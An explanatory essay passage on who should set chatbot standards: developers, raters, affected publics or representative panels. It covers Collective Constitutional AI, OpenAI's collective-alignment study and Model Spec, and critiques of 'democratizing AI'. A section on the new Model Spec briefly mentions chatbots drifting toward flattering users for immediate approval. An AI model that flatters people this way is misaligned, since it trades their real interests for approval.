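When a chatbot causes harm, people need to know whom to hold responsible. Coyne accepts this as a reason to leave some decisions with developers, since a developer that defers to raters has an excuse for not stepping in. He adds that companies have an interest in their products and reputations, so a developer may reasonably choose a formal or cheerful tone without consulting the public.

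Nobody elected the developers, however, and Coyne warns that leaving decisions to them risks elitism and paternalism. How much this matters depends on whether people can avoid the developer's choices. Steingrüber and Baum argue that a user whose assistant refuses to buy meat is no more coerced than a shopper in a vegan supermarket, as long as she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself. But she may be coerced if that assistant is the standard way to shop, or if every assistant follows the same rule. They therefore recommend safeguards against AI monopolies and systems that are too uniformly aligned.

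Competition does less to protect people who are not the customer. If someone uses a chatbot to write a false complaint about a neighbour, the neighbour can't avoid the harm by switching to another chatbot.

### People who never asked for the output

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that developers should listen to the people their systems affect, even if this doesn't improve the systems, because listening is part of treating people as equals and not dominating them. They draw on research showing that people are more satisfied with a decision, whether or not it goes their way, if they had a chance to be heard and felt the decision-maker considered their needs.

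Wielinga and Buijsman also cite a 2019 experiment in which groups could discuss and change how an algorithm had divided goods among them. About 80% of the groups changed nothing, yet having the option made the algorithm seem fairer. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may have discovered that the division was already the best available. The result also suggests that a company could make a process feel fairer without changing any decisions. Wielinga and Buijsman also require decision-makers to be willing to consider people's needs and to make this willingness clear.

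On some questions, affected people know more than anyone else, which partly answers the worry that the public knows little about medicine, law or language models. Coyne notes that members of a group can often foresee harms to it that outsiders would miss.

A representative sample is a poor way to find members of small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of its members. A developer looking for evidence of harm should deliberately recruit people from such groups. If the sample's judgments are supposed to have authority, the developer must also explain why these groups should get a larger share of the votes than their share of the population.

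### Attempts to involve the public

In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model replaces human raters and compares outputs using written principles. Anthropic's designers chose the original principles. In a later version, Collective Constitutional AI (2024), the principles came from members of the public. Coyne sees this as a mixture of authority and evidence, because the public chooses the principles and the language model applies them using what it has learned about words such as "harmful" from human writing.

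The public therefore influences only the wording of the principles. Someone who votes for a principle about respecting people doesn't judge whether a particular reply is respectful. According to Anthropic's explanation of the original method, which Buyl and colleagues quote, the model drew one principle at a time when comparing outputs. This leaves unclear what should happen when two principles conflict. If the collective version worked the same way, the public chose the principles but not their relative importance.

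In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues call this project and Meta's Community Forums promising first steps. They think democratic methods are particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later attempt to compare public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. They ranked four replies to each request and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Spec.

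On average, people agreed with the language model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of replies, guessing would have produced 50% agreement. OpenAI had trained the language model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training more than the Spec. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

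OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It had a reasonable argument for keeping the final say, because participants had judged single conversations and could not see risks such as large-scale political manipulation. But it didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about people's standards but had no authority over the result.

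They were not a representative sample of the world either. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English. OpenAI acknowledges these limits and also says that a process with many automated steps may not be legitimate enough.

### The case against democratizing AI

Technology companies sometimes use "democratizing AI" to mean making it widely available. Millions of people can use a chatbot without having a say in how it behaves. The philosophical debate is therefore about the stronger demand for new forms of democratic control over AI, beyond what governments and companies already do.

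Himmelreich (2022) opposes that demand in *Against “Democratizing AI”*. He argues that wider public participation doesn't answer a real need for legitimacy, overlaps with existing institutions, and takes so many resources that it creates injustices. He also argues that popular decisions have moral blind spots of their own, and that wider participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. On this view, improving regulators would do more good than having more people rank chatbot replies.

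The coercion argument partly answers Himmelreich's objection about legitimacy. If people can't realistically avoid a system, its developer has power over them that needs justifying. The objection is much stronger when people can easily go elsewhere. Wielinga and Buijsman would not make the need for participation depend on whether people can avoid the system, because they think affected people deserve a hearing anyway.

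*Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (Noorman and Swierstra, 2023) objects that calls for outside democratic control underestimate how far AI already influences democratic processes. An elected government may be a less independent check on chatbots if voters get their political information from those chatbots.

For preference data, a public panel would duplicate little existing regulation, because the AI and medical-device rules described in the previous section largely leave developers to decide whose judgment of quality counts. Cost is a more serious objection than overlap. OpenAI's project was small, and a panel that represented users worldwide, in their own languages, on every disputed subject would be far more expensive.

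Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They warn against dismissing democratization too early, but they accept that it may have real drawbacks and do not prove that it would work.

### OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's rules combine several of these claims. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says that any employee can propose changes and that staff from across the company approve the final version. It does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be ruling on morality very broadly. Its fixed limits already involve some such rulings, but OpenAI says it limits intellectual freedom only when it believes this is necessary.

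OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the rules around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI calls the first value "the foundation", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the limits, companies building on its models direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged from the previous version.

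In Coyne's terms, the limits extend OpenAI's judgment, while users have authority over their own tasks. Neither overrides the other because they apply to different decisions.

The new Spec also addresses the worry that users prefer flattery. OpenAI doesn't want its model to aim for immediate approval, but it also doesn't want the model to decide privately what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but she decides whether to send it. A thumbs-up records only her immediate approval. To learn whether the advice was good, OpenAI could ask her again a week later, when she has seen the reply.

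People affected by other users' requests have no place in the hierarchy. They depend on OpenAI's limits and on the value of care, which includes attending to their circumstances. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can explicitly override, though this may make little practical difference.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance and admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

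### One answer and four kinds of evaluator

Coyne recommends that developers choose evaluators for each quality they care about, rather than ask one group of raters for an overall verdict. Suppose a user writes, "My brother says the 2020 US election was stolen. Is he right?" The chatbot replies, "No. Biden won, and only a fool would think otherwise." The reply is accurate, tactless and politically contested.

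| Question about the reply | What evaluators contribute | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | Evidence about facts | People who know the election records |
| Does the tone suit the product? | Extension | Raters who follow the developer's guidelines |
| Is the insult offensive? | Evidence about a community's standards | A representative sample of that community |
| Should the chatbot take a position at all? | Authority | A representative panel whose decision the developer accepts |

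Separating the questions resolves much of the dispute. A single rater who rejected the reply might have objected to the insult, the politics or the facts, and a reward model would have no way to distinguish these reasons. With separate labels, the developer can see that the problem is in the second half of the sentence. "No. Biden won, and dozens of lawsuits failed to overturn the result" is just as accurate and much less rude. The accuracy score also doesn't depend on how many people share the brother's belief.

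The method costs more because each question needs its own raters and checks. Even good labels may not have the intended effect on the finished chatbot. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models can closely match how raters prioritise conflicting principles, but that a language model trained with those reward models may not end up with the same priorities.

The choice between the polite, accurate reply and a neutral one, such as "People disagree about that", is harder. Suppose the fact-checkers give the accurate reply 95 points out of 100 and the neutral one 40, because it avoids the question. On the panel, 40% want the chatbot to answer and 60% want it to stay neutral. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two results, the accurate reply wins only if the fact-checkers' scores get more than about 27% of the weight.

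Averaging also takes away the panel's final say. A binding decision would follow the 60% majority regardless of the fact-checkers' scores, but once the developer weighs the panel's votes against accuracy, those votes are treated as evidence rather than as an exercise of authority. A panel might also vote for neutrality because its members dislike the true answer. The developer could reduce that risk by asking the panel about general types of question before anyone sees a particular reply.

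Coyne acknowledges leaving the weighing unresolved. He points out that a single overall rating also contains a hidden weighting, and suggests applying his three views again. The developer could set the weight itself, survey people about it, or let a representative panel decide. But someone must first choose among those options. Steingrüber and Baum describe a similar difficulty with democratic methods in general: a vote needs rules, which some people may reasonably reject, and a vote on the rules would need rules too.

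They suggest that combining expert judgment with public input may work better than using either alone. For example, the public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add missing ones or veto some. In the election case, experts could rule out false replies and the panel could choose among the rest. The reply "People disagree about that" would pass the experts' check because it is true, and the panel could still choose it over a reply that answers the question. To prevent this, the developer would have to decide that informing the user matters more than staying neutral, a choice it had hoped to avoid.
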